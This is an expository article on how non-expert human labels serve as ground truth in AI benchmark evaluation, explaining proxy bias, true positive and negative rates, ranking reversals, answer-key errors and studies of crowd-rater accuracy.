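# Non-expert human labels as ground truth in the evaluation of frontier AI models

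## How human labels came to stand for the truth

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines it as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that technology executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated tests of this kind as "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

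An objective measure needs correct answers to measure against, and these usually come from people. A rater is a person who labels a test item or judges a model's answer. The label is the verdict the rater records, such as "B", "correct", "unsafe" or "the left-hand reply is better". Many raters are non-experts, meaning they lack the training to settle a hard question unaided. Researchers usually hire them through a crowdsourcing website and pay them by the task.

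Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker point out that standard evaluation methods do not usually count these labels as a source of uncertainty. The margin of error beside a model's score typically accounts for chance in the selection of test questions, but not for the possibility that some of the recorded answers are wrong.

### Where people supply the labels

People write answer keys, the recorded correct answers or tests that a program can use to score any number of models. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed 2,500 questions at the edge of their fields, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Other keys come from crowds. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several classic ones, including ImageNet, the photograph collection central to image recognition research in the 2010s, and MNLI,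 a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both keys combine several raters' labels for each item.

A key of short answers is little help in marking a proof or a page of advice. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, tasks that matter in practice seldom have short right-or-wrong answers. Somebody therefore has to read what the model wrote and mark it. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering earned 16 euros an hour marking a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, with reference answers provided. The researchers had used another model's marks for training but wanted human marks for the final test. The human and model marks agreed on 91 to 95 percent of answers, depending on the source of the problems.

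Researchers now often check machine marking against human marking. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol acted as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Three graduate students marked answers from four frontier models by the same criteria. The judge and the students agreed on 90 to 93 percent of verdicts and ranked the four models in the same order, though the judge scored every model slightly higher, by 1.44 percentage points on average. The researchers took this as evidence that the judge was reliable, but that conclusion holds only to the extent that the students were right.

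People also choose the better of two answers. On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes before seeing their names. Nobody writes an answer key. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two votes in three. Arena's voters are unpaid and include researchers, students and casual users, and the site presents this breadth as an advantage over "just expert opinion".

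### Why researchers turned to crowds

In the early decades of language processing, specialists labelled the data, and researchers treated any disagreement among them as error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces the change from the 1990s onward, as the field moved to everyday language on the web and large-scale crowdsourcing replaced domain experts. Expert labelling was slow and expensive, but researchers lacked evidence that cheap labels were good enough.

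Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, compared non-expert labels with expert ones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five labelling jobs that experts had already done. In one job, ten workers scored each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Six experts had scored the same headlines. The researchers calculated the correlation between each expert's scores and the average of the other five experts' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and they compared the workers with expert averages in the same way. Averaged across the emotions, the correlation was 0.42 for a single worker, 0.58 for a single expert, 0.59 for the average of four workers and 0.67 for the average of ten. Fear was the only emotion for which the average of ten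 workers (0.69) fell slightly short of a single expert (0.71).

The other tasks gave similar results. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence followed from another, their vote matched the expert label on 89.7 percent of pairs, while experts in earlier studies agreed with one another on 91 to 96 percent. All 21,690 labels in the study cost $25.82.

The choice of tasks limits what one can conclude from this. Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they thought were natural and learnable for non-experts, and they asked only for a number or a choice from a short list. Anyone who reads English can see that "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", and no question in the study required years of training. For the headlines, the study compared non-experts' labels with expert opinion, so the result shows that a few non-experts' averaged labels can reproduce expert opinion about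 a headline's mood.

In one task, workers chose the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages, and their majority label differed from the experts' label only once. That passage began with the Egyptian president announcing a visit to Libya. The experts had labeled the sense as "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed.

### Truth, proxies and two kinds of error

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For the Egyptian president, it was "head of a country" even during the years when the answer key had something else. An expert label is a specialist's verdict. It is the best available substitute for ground truth, but it can be wrong. Researchers often use "ground truth" more loosely, for whatever labels a dataset contains. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, the "ground-truth" label is a verdict of safe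 or unsafe on which at least four out of five language models agreed. Crowd workers whose main language matched the text gave the same verdict in 81.6 percent of the cases they checked, but this agreement rate doesn't show whether the models or the workers were right in the rest.

Researchers use both the models' verdicts and the crowd workers' verdicts as proxy labels, which are cheap substitutes for the truth. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a simple way to describe how good a proxy is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so its true score, b, is 0.80. A non-expert rater then marks every answer without knowing which 800 are right.

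- Of the 800 right answers, the rater marks 720 as right. The true positive rate, p, is 720/800, or 0.90.
- Of the 200 wrong answers, the rater marks 140 as wrong. The true negative rate, q, is 140/200, or 0.70.

The rater has passed 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the model's score on the proxy is 78 percent. The two-point difference from its true score is the proxy bias. Let s be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let s̃ be 1 when the rater passes it and 0 when the rater fails it. Then b = P(s = 1), p = P(s̃ = 1 | s = 1) and q = P(s̃ = 0 | s = 0). Every answer falls into one of four groups (right or wrong, passed or failed) whose shares add up to one, so these three numbers determine how often the truth and the proxy agree.

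Dorner and colleagues wrote mainly about LLM judges, but they note that the mathematics applies equally to crowd workers standing in for experts. It also covers safety tests, where s records whether a reply is safe, and contests between two models, where s records whether a reply beat its rival. They define p and q separately for each model under test, because the same rater may catch a weak model's crude mistakes but miss a strong model's subtle ones, and so have a different q for each.

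Averaging across raters reduces random errors, which vary from rater to rater, but not systematic errors, which raters share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the sources of error with raters who judge the same claims twice. One rater accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the second time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes such lapses to momentary inattention or fatigue, and another rater would probably lapse on a different claim. A rater without medical knowledge rejects, both times, the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. Other raters will outweigh this mistake if only one person in the pool lacks the knowledge, but if nobody has medical training, they may all make it, and hiring more raters like them will not help.

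Chew and colleagues write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the truth about the item, β_j the error that comes from the item's difficulty, ρ_i the rater's lasting tendencies and σ_ijt the noise of the moment. They then estimated how much each source of error mattered in a set of 500 sentence pairs, which four people had labelled and then judged again two months later. Errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less from rater to rater (0.30) and least from one occasion to the next (0.22). With only four raters, the middle figure is rough, and an "error" in this analysis was a departure from the group's own consensus. Still, mistakes clustered on particular items, which is not what one would see if they were all random slips.

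### Fact, preference and legitimate disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has one correct verdict, which is true for questions of fact. A proof is either valid or has a gap, and a rater who passes a proof with a gap is wrong, no matter how many other raters agree or how confident they are.

If a company wants to know which of two replies its users like better, the answer is a fact about the users, and no specialist can overrule them. LMArena, as Arena then called itself, described its leaderboard as "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer", and for that purpose the crowd's preferences are the ground truth. For such cases, Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd-worker population would choose. That population as a whole cannot be mistaken about its own preferences, but a sample of it can still mislead. A voter can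 misclick, five voters can happen to be unusual, and the people who visit a website may differ from those whose preferences the company cares about.

Other questions have more than one defensible answer. Whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive is a question about the remark, so a count of likes does not settle it, but reasonable people can still disagree. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one rater calls the remark offensive on both occasions and another calls it inoffensive on both, and neither has made a mistake. To allow for this, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth μ_j with a truth for each rater, μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij captures that rater's stable reading of the item. A rater can still make an error, but only by giving a label that the same person would later reject.

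Many researchers now treat disagreement between raters as information. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a shift away from assuming that each item has one hidden truth. It cites a taxonomy that separates subjective disagreement from disagreement caused by noise, such as sloppy work or missing information. The subjective part can be large. Xu and colleagues report an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI replies, in which raters disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

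So "label error" has a clear meaning only for questions of fact, but one vote often covers more than one kind of question. A person who picks the better of two replies to a medical question is judging both whether the advice is correct and how pleasant it is to read, and Xu and colleagues note that raters weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently. The vote is a sound record of what people like, but it is a proxy label, with some unknown p and q, for which reply is medically right.

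### When the rater knows less than the model

In 2008 the workers on Mechanical Turk understood English far better than the software that would learn from their labels. Relying on those labels tacitly assumed this advantage, which human labelers no longer have for much of what people ask frontier models to do. An article in ACM Queue compares evaluators now to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. The Max Planck Institute essay calls the problem existential for benchmarks, since researchers are running out of ways to test models whose abilities exceed those of the evaluators. Research on "scalable oversight" starts from the same difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes its central challenge as getting a reliable signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system under supervision.

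A rater who cannot follow a flawed proof may pass it because it looks like a proof, which lowers q. A rater who holds a common misconception will mark down a correct answer, which lowers p, as in the vitamin D example. Both mistakes come from a lack of knowledge rather than carelessness, so paying raters to concentrate harder would do little to prevent them, and other raters with the same schooling are likely to make them too.

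The ACM Queue article considers three ways to evaluate a model that outperforms its evaluators. The first is to test whether the output does its job, for instance by running a program the model wrote. No one has to read the output, but someone must be able to specify the job in advance. The second is to have another AI model grade the output. The third is to compare models with one another, but someone still has to decide which answer is better.

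## How label errors change scores and rankings

A model's score on proxy labels counts every answer that the proxy passes, right or wrong. With a true score of b and a proxy whose true positive and true negative rates are p and q, right answers that pass contribute bp and wrong answers that pass contribute (1 − b)(1 − q). Hence

measured score = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q).

Subtracting the true score, b, leaves the proxy bias:

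proxy bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

Passing wrong answers raises the score by (1 − q)(1 − b), and failing right answers lowers it by (1 − p)b. The rater in the earlier example passed 60 wrong answers and failed 80 right ones, so the score was two points too low. If the rater had failed only 60 right answers, the errors would have cancelled out and the score would have been exactly correct, despite 120 mistaken verdicts.

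The measured score is a linear function of the true score b, (p + q − 1)b + (1 − q). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) plot this line in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for a judge with p = 0.90 and q = 0.70, the same rates as that rater. A model that is never right scores 30 percent and a perfect model scores 90 percent, so measured scores span only 60 points. The measured and true scores are equal at 75 percent, or in general at (1 − q)/(2 − p − q). Models with true scores below that point score too high, and those above it score too low. A judge that passes everything (p = 1, q = 0) gives every model 100 percent.

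### How a weaker model can win

Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers from each of two models. Model A is right on 90 percent of items. The raters pass 85 percent of its right answers and reject 40 percent of its wrong ones, so 765 right answers and 60 wrong ones pass, and A scores 82.5 percent. Model B is right on 80 percent of items, but it writes persuasively. The raters pass 90 percent of its right answers and reject 20 percent of its wrong ones, so 720 right answers and 160 wrong ones pass, and B scores 88 percent. The raters' labels therefore place A 5.5 points behind B, even though A's true accuracy is 10 points higher.

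A bigger test makes the wrong winner look more certain, because it shrinks the margin of error without changing the biases of −7.5 points for A and +8 points for B. If the two models answer separate random samples of questions, the 95 percent margin of error on B's apparent lead is about 3 points with 1,000 answers each and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two larger models then judged whether the reasoning in each answer, with the final letter removed, led to the correct option. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The margins of error around both figures excluded a tie.

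The judges' error rates explain the result. Mistral Large, one of the judges, passed 98.8 percent of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. It rejected only 39.5 percent of Qwen's wrong answers and 34.8 percent of Gemma's. Some of the gap in pass rates for right answers may reflect the set-up, since a judge is arguably correct to reject a correct letter backed by thin reasoning. Anyone who read the raw scores as accuracy would still have picked the wrong model.

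### When the order survives

If the bias is the same for every model, it cancels in any comparison. Raters who added eight points to every model's score would give A 98 percent and B 88 percent, and both the order and the gap would be correct. If the biases differ, A still ranks ahead as long as B's bias exceeds A's by less than the true gap between them. In the example, the biases differ by 15.5 points and the true gap is 10, so the order flips. According to Dorner and colleagues, a large enough sample will rank a whole leaderboard correctly if every model's bias is smaller than half the smallest true gap between any two models.

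Raters who treat every model the same way can still bias the models' scores by different amounts, because the bias depends on b as well as on p and q. Suppose the raters had treated B as they treated A, passing 85 percent of its right answers and rejecting 40 percent of its wrong ones. B would have scored 80 percent, with no bias, while A's bias stayed at −7.5 points. A would have led by 2.5 points instead of 10. Fiedler notes that when two models share the same p and q, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1, which is 0.25 here. The ranking is correct if p + q is greater than 1 and reversed if it is less than 1. If p + q equals 1, the verdicts have no connection with the truth and every model gets the same score.

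Inaccurate labels can still give an accurate gap between two models if they bias both scores by similar amounts. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, overestimated Gemma's and Qwen's scores by similar amounts. It put Gemma 2.5 points ahead, close to the true gap of 2.6, although it rejected only about three in ten of the models' wrong answers. Fiedler calls this a coincidence, and the biology results support that reading, since the same judge ranked the same two models in the wrong order there. A correct ranking on one subject is therefore weak evidence that the biases will cancel on another.

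### Why agreement misleads

Researchers often justify cheap labels by their agreement rate with experts. In the notation used here,

agreement rate = bp + (1 − b)q.

For Model A this is 80.5 percent and for Model B it is 76 percent. Neither figure gives any hint that the ranking is wrong. The raters who treat both models alike have exactly the same agreement rates, and they rank the models correctly:

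| Raters | Agreement on A | Agreement on B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by B's writing | 80.5% | 76% | 82.5% | 88% |
| Equally strict with both models | 80.5% | 76% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Pass every answer | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Raters who pass every output without reading it have the highest agreement rate. They are right whenever the model is right, which frontier models usually are. The better the model, the easier it is for raters to reach a high agreement rate without noticing any errors.

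Raters can produce an accurate score and a high agreement rate without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If raters passed a random 90 percent of Model A's answers, they would give A its true score of 90 percent and agree with the truth on 82 percent of answers, more than the raters who actually read them. Dorner and colleagues prove that verdicts unrelated to the truth can give an unbiased score at any agreement rate from 50 percent up to, but not including, 100 percent. Such verdicts save no expert labelling, and even informative labels from a proxy less accurate than the model can save at most half of it. Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting the average of p and q instead. That average is 50 percent both for raters who pass everything and for raters who pass answers at random, and 62.5 percent for the original raters of Model A.

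The agreement rate limits how large the bias can be, but only loosely. A proxy can disagree with the truth by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one. The agreement rate depends on the sum of these mistakes, while the bias is the wrong answers passed minus the right answers failed. For A, the raters fail right answers worth 13.5 points and pass wrong answers worth 6, so agreement is 80.5 percent and the bias is −7.5 points. For B, they fail right answers worth 8 points and pass wrong answers worth 16, so agreement is 76 percent and the bias is +8 points. If all the mistakes are of one kind, the bias is as large as the total disagreement.

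Proposition 2 in Dorner and colleagues is based on this. With an agreement rate of r, a model's score can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. The bias can reach +(1 − r) whenever the model's true score is at most r, and −(1 − r) whenever its error rate is at most r. One model's score may therefore be 1 − r too low while another's is 1 − r too high, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the correct order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

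When raters' labels are correct for 90 percent of each model's answers, the better model is guaranteed to rank higher only if it leads by more than 20 points. For example, one model might be right on 85 percent of items and another on 70 percent. At 90 percent agreement, the stronger model scores 75 percent if the raters' only mistakes are to fail its right answers, and the weaker model scores 80 percent if their only mistakes are to pass its wrong ones, so the weaker model ranks higher. Leading models often differ by only a couple of points, and guaranteeing the order of two models two points apart would require more than 99 percent agreement for each. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, LLM judges agreed with experts 85 percent of the time, which guarantees the order only if the models are more than 30 points apart.

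The proposition describes the worst case and assumes nothing about p and q beyond the agreement rate they produce. Rankings will often be right at much lower agreement, as in the second row of the table. But relying on that requires evidence about the direction of the mistakes for each model, which an agreement rate does not contain.

### Errors in an answer key

An answer key measures whether a model's answers match the recorded ones, which is only a proxy for whether they are correct. If 5 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent. A model that scores 97 percent must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the labelers or because the key was in its training data.

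A small share of wrong answer keys matters little while models are weak. For example, an older model might correctly answer 600 of 1,000 short-answer questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key and its wrong answers never match a wrong key, about 30 of its correct answers will be marked wrong, along with all 400 of its wrong answers. Only about 7 percent of the roughly 430 answers marked wrong would then be correct.

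A model that answers 98 percent of the same questions correctly makes only 20 mistakes, but the key wrongly marks about 49 of its 980 right answers as failures. Right answers therefore make up 71 percent of its 69 failures. The key is no worse than before, but the model now makes so few mistakes that the key's errors cause most of its recorded failures. In audits of real benchmarks, the model's own mistakes can account for an even smaller share. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists re-examined 152 apparent failures on three physics tests and attributed only four to the model.

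By the same arithmetic, benchmark builders who look for hard questions by keeping those that current models get wrong also raise the share of mislabelled questions. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice since the original crowd labels. By the more recent relabelling, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong overall, but 61 percent are wrong among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that selecting those images kept about a fifth of the mislabelled ones and fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The two relabellings agree on only 86 percent of images, but the older one gives an even higher share of wrong labels among the selected images, 69 percent.

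Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built from such failures. On the half that comes from ImageNet, 51 percent of the best model's errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. When Guo accepted only the objects that the relabellers had found in each image, and left out images with no suitable object, the model's score rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The rise was small because the model gained credit for 26 percent of its former errors but lost it for 13 percent of its former successes, where it had matched a wrong label, and these were nearly equal numbers of answers.

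The corrections changed the order of models only modestly. Guo compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and found a value of 0.93, with models in the top ten moving by up to two places. But even small corrections can change the order of models whose scores are close. In word sense disambiguation, the task in which Snow's workers had to interpret "president", the best language models now score about 95 percent. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review suspicious items in a standard test that others had already corrected once. The lexicographers changed another 211 labels and removed 56 items. Philippov and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong, so label errors alone can reverse the order of two models a fraction of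 a point apart. On the corrected test, the differences between the top three model families were too small to be statistically meaningful.

### Random errors shrink the gap

On some tests, every question has two possible answers, such as "valid" or "invalid" for a proof. A right answer then passes when the label is correct, and a wrong answer passes when the label is wrong, because there is only one wrong option. If each label is correct with probability c, and label errors are random and unrelated to the models' mistakes, then p and q both equal c and the measured score is (2c − 1)b + (1 − c).

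A true gap between two models therefore shrinks by the factor 2c − 1, as Dorner and Hardt show. At c = 0.8, Model A's 90 percent becomes 74 percent and Model B's 80 percent becomes 68 percent. The models stay in the right order, but the gap falls from 10 points to 6. The sampling noise hardly changes, because it depends mainly on how often the two models give different answers. Since noise falls with the square root of the number of items, detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many items. If A and B make their mistakes independently, the gap reaches two standard errors at 100 items with a perfect key and at about 285 with this one.

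The gap shrinks less when questions have more than two options, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, the factor at c = 0.8 is 0.8 − 0.2/3, so about 73 percent of the gap remains. In either case, a larger test compensates for the smaller gap.

### Shared errors can reverse the ranking

Label errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Items on which two models give the same answer cannot separate them, so the ranking depends entirely on the items where they differ. Suppose that A and B are both right on 75 percent of the two-option items, only A is right on 15 percent, only B is right on 5 percent, and both are wrong on the rest. Dorner and Hardt let the labels have one accuracy, c_A, on the items that only A gets right and another, c_B, on the items that only B gets right. The expected measured gap is then

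(2c_A − 1) × 15 − (2c_B − 1) × 5 points.

If c_A and c_B are both 0.8, A leads by 6 points, as before. If c_A is 0.6 and c_B is 0.9, A's lead is 3 − 4 = −1, so B leads by 1 point, even though most labels are correct on both kinds of item.

Dorner and Hardt consider this unusual. They expect the items that the better model gets wrong to be hard for the raters too, which would make c_B the lower of the two and guarantee that A stays ahead. As an exception, they give the example of a weaker model that trained on part of the test set and so learned its label errors. Their expectation is reasonable when people and models struggle with the same items. It is less safe for a model that knows more than its raters, because its lead may come from the items that the raters get wrong.

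Proposition 1 in Dorner and colleagues takes this to its limit. The labels come from a classifier, and every model under test is right wherever that classifier is right. To put it another way, the classifier is never right where a tested model is wrong. The tested models agree with it on all the items it gets right. On the items it gets wrong, a model that gives the correct answer disagrees with the label and fails. A model that makes the same mistake agrees with the label and passes. This gives

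measured score = the classifier's accuracy + 1 − the model's true score.

Suppose the classifier is right only on the 75 percent of items that A and B both get right. Any improvement in either model then lowers its score by the same amount. A scores 85 percent and B scores 95 percent. A model that copied the classifier's answers would score 100 percent, and a perfect model would score 75 percent. A key with the same 75 percent accuracy but random errors would give A 70 percent and B 65 percent, correctly ranking A above B.

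The result assumes that each item has only two possible answers and that the tested models never miss an item the classifier gets right. Dorner and colleagues base the second assumption on earlier research, which found that a better classifier seldom fails where a weaker one succeeds. Real models only approximate this. With more than two options, a model can also give a different wrong answer from the classifier's. The ranking still reverses if all the tested models repeat the classifier's wrong answers at the same rate, but the gaps between scores are smaller. If they never repeat them, every model gets the same score.

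Dorner and colleagues tested how far the problem extends beyond these assumptions by replacing the MMLU answer key with answers from GPT-4, which gets 84 percent of the questions right. They used these labels to score Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Each fictitious model was therefore better than Claude, but GPT-4's labels badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, they scored the ten best models on HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024, using answers from Llama-3 70B, which gets 79 percent of MMLU right. The resulting ranking bore little resemblance to the true one, though it was not fully reversed.

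For comparison, they simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. By the four-option formula, such labels shrink each true gap to slightly less than half its size. With thousands of questions, the judge still reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly.

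## How accurate non-expert raters are

Few studies report p and q, the true positive and true negative rates, for human raters. Most give non-experts items that specialists have labelled and report how often the two groups agree. If the items have definite answers and the specialists are right, the agreement rate is the non-experts' accuracy.

### Two tasks with definite answers

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people each sort 48 Reddit comments by whether "they" meant a group (plural), anyone of a certain kind (generic) or one particular person (singular). They first read a 250-word explanation and ten examples. Random guessing would get a third of the comments right. Hartmann wrote the answer key, and a colleague trained in linguistics mostly agreed with it (kappa = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

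The study recruited most of its raters through Prolific, a crowdsourcing website. The 25 workers with no background in linguistics were right 69.0 percent of the time, and the 41 who had listed "English language" among their skills were right 68.5 percent of the time. Hartmann suspects that many of the 41 did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. A researcher who filters for specialists on such a site may therefore still be hiring non-experts. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes reached 80.8 percent, though nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, their lead could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

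An older study shows how much the result depends on what researchers do with the labels. By 2023 several papers had reported that GPT-4 labelled text better than crowd workers, and critics replied that those papers had managed their workers badly. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) aimed to test crowd workers fairly. They hired 415 workers on Mechanical Turk to sort 3,177 pieces of biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. The workers had watched a tutorial and passed a qualifying task. The researchers used a pathologist's labels as the answer key.

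Most of the workers matched the pathologist on only 20 to 30 percent of the pieces. A majority vote of twenty workers matched on 44 or 48 percent, depending on the design of the web page. The researchers then dropped workers who did badly on a few abstracts that the first author had labelled, and combined the remaining labels with an algorithm that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. This raised accuracy to 81.5 percent at best, just below GPT-4's 83.6 percent. The accuracy of crowd workers on this one task therefore ranged from about 25 percent to over 80 percent, so readers learn very little about the quality of a paper's labels if they know only that crowd workers supplied them.

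### Raters who miss what is wrong

Accuracy figures like these don't show the direction of the mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), the mistakes leaned one way. The study used 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds, with 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own questions about the response, 21 in all, such as how far the response would make the person feel understood. Three communication scholars, all co-authors of the paper, answered the questions for every conversation. So did Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and crowd workers, usually one to four per conversation.

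Kumar and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the model and the experts, but only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.) The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

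One supporter replied to a worried colleague, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the colleague's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but the other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48 percent of the conversations where the experts judged a response dismissive, at least one worker read it as validating or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

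If such raters had to decide whether a chatbot's replies were good enough, they would pass many that an expert would fail, so their q would be low. Raters who are equally lenient to all models raise the scores of weaker models most, because those models give more wrong answers that raters can pass. The differences between models then look smaller than they are.

Leniency also appears on a more factual task. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 400 short texts was consistent with its source. A summary, for instance, was inconsistent if it said anything that the article did not support. All three workers agreed on only 41 percent of the texts, and their kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. By majority vote, they labelled 76 percent of the texts consistent, whereas the share originally labelled consistent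 in the four source datasets ranged from 11 to 53 percent.

The experts in this study, two of its authors, tended to err in the same direction. They labelled 222 disputed texts separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69 percent went from consistent to inconsistent, where one expert had found a problem the other had overlooked. A reader has to find an inconsistency to report it, so anyone who reads too quickly will tend to label the text consistent.

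Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models label such texts far better than ordinary crowd workers, but their design somewhat favours the models. Experts re-examined a text only when a group of models labelled it differently from the original, so every correction moved a label towards the models' labels, and mistakes shared by the models and the original label went uncorrected. The workers' failure to agree with one another, however, doesn't depend on the corrected labels.

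The corrections also changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it may have learned their labelling mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. Dorner and Hardt had allowed for this exception.

### Missing knowledge, poor attention and unclear instructions

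Raters can give wrong labels because they don't know enough, aren't paying attention or have misunderstood the task. Better pay might help only with inattention.

Most of the gap between a typical worker and the pathologist on the biomedical abstracts must have come from something other than missing specialist knowledge. He and colleagues' first author, a doctoral student in informatics, was not a biomedical specialist but knew the labelling scheme well and had every reason to be careful. The student labelled all 200 abstracts and matched the pathologist on 85.9 percent of the pieces, slightly more than GPT-4. However, the researchers had picked a moderately difficult task. A rater can often tell that a sentence reports a finding without understanding the finding, but cannot check a proof without understanding it. The result is therefore weak evidence about raters who mark answers at the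 edge of a specialist field.

A little training may not be enough when raters lack knowledge. One of Kumar and colleagues' four sets of labels came from eight freelancers who had up to an hour of training, with feedback. One question was only whether the response tried to explore the other person's experiences and feelings. Pairs of experts agreed on it with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84, while the freelancers' agreement with the experts was 0.51. Kumar and colleagues cannot tell whether the freelancers used different standards from the experts, such as giving credit for good intentions, or made less effort.

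Researchers test for effort with attention checks, items so easy that anyone who reads them should get them right. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) gave each of 124 Prolific workers ten items, including two attention checks. The workers compared a hotel's description with a line of advertising that a language model had written from it, and marked any words that the description didn't support. In one check, the description was of a hotel in Dubai and the advertisement promised views across the Hudson River to Liberty Island.

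Only 24 percent passed, even though all the workers were native English speakers with approval ratings above 90 percent and the researchers had run three pilot studies to make the instructions clear. Passing would also have raised a worker's pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

The workers also marked many errors that were not there. In-house specialists reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found nothing wrong in 32. These false alarms were more common with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. Inattention on this task thus lowered p as well as q. The false alarms also followed a pattern, since any hurried reader would be tempted to do the same with a long text.

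In an earlier set of labels for the same kind of advertisement, with a single check and a simpler question, about two thirds of the raters passed, so the 24 percent is not a general rate of carelessness. Nahum and colleagues found that workers who labelled many texts were more accurate than the majority, who stopped after a few, perhaps because accuracy improves with practice or because diligent people stay longer.

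Unclear instructions can mislead even careful raters. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had students read German restaurant reviews and record what each sentence said about the food, service, atmosphere and price. The students were supposed to leave a category blank if the sentence did not mention it. Two of them consistently marked it "neutral" instead, despite having written guidelines and a video. In two of the five batches, agreement among the students fell from over 80 percent to about 50. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' instructions.

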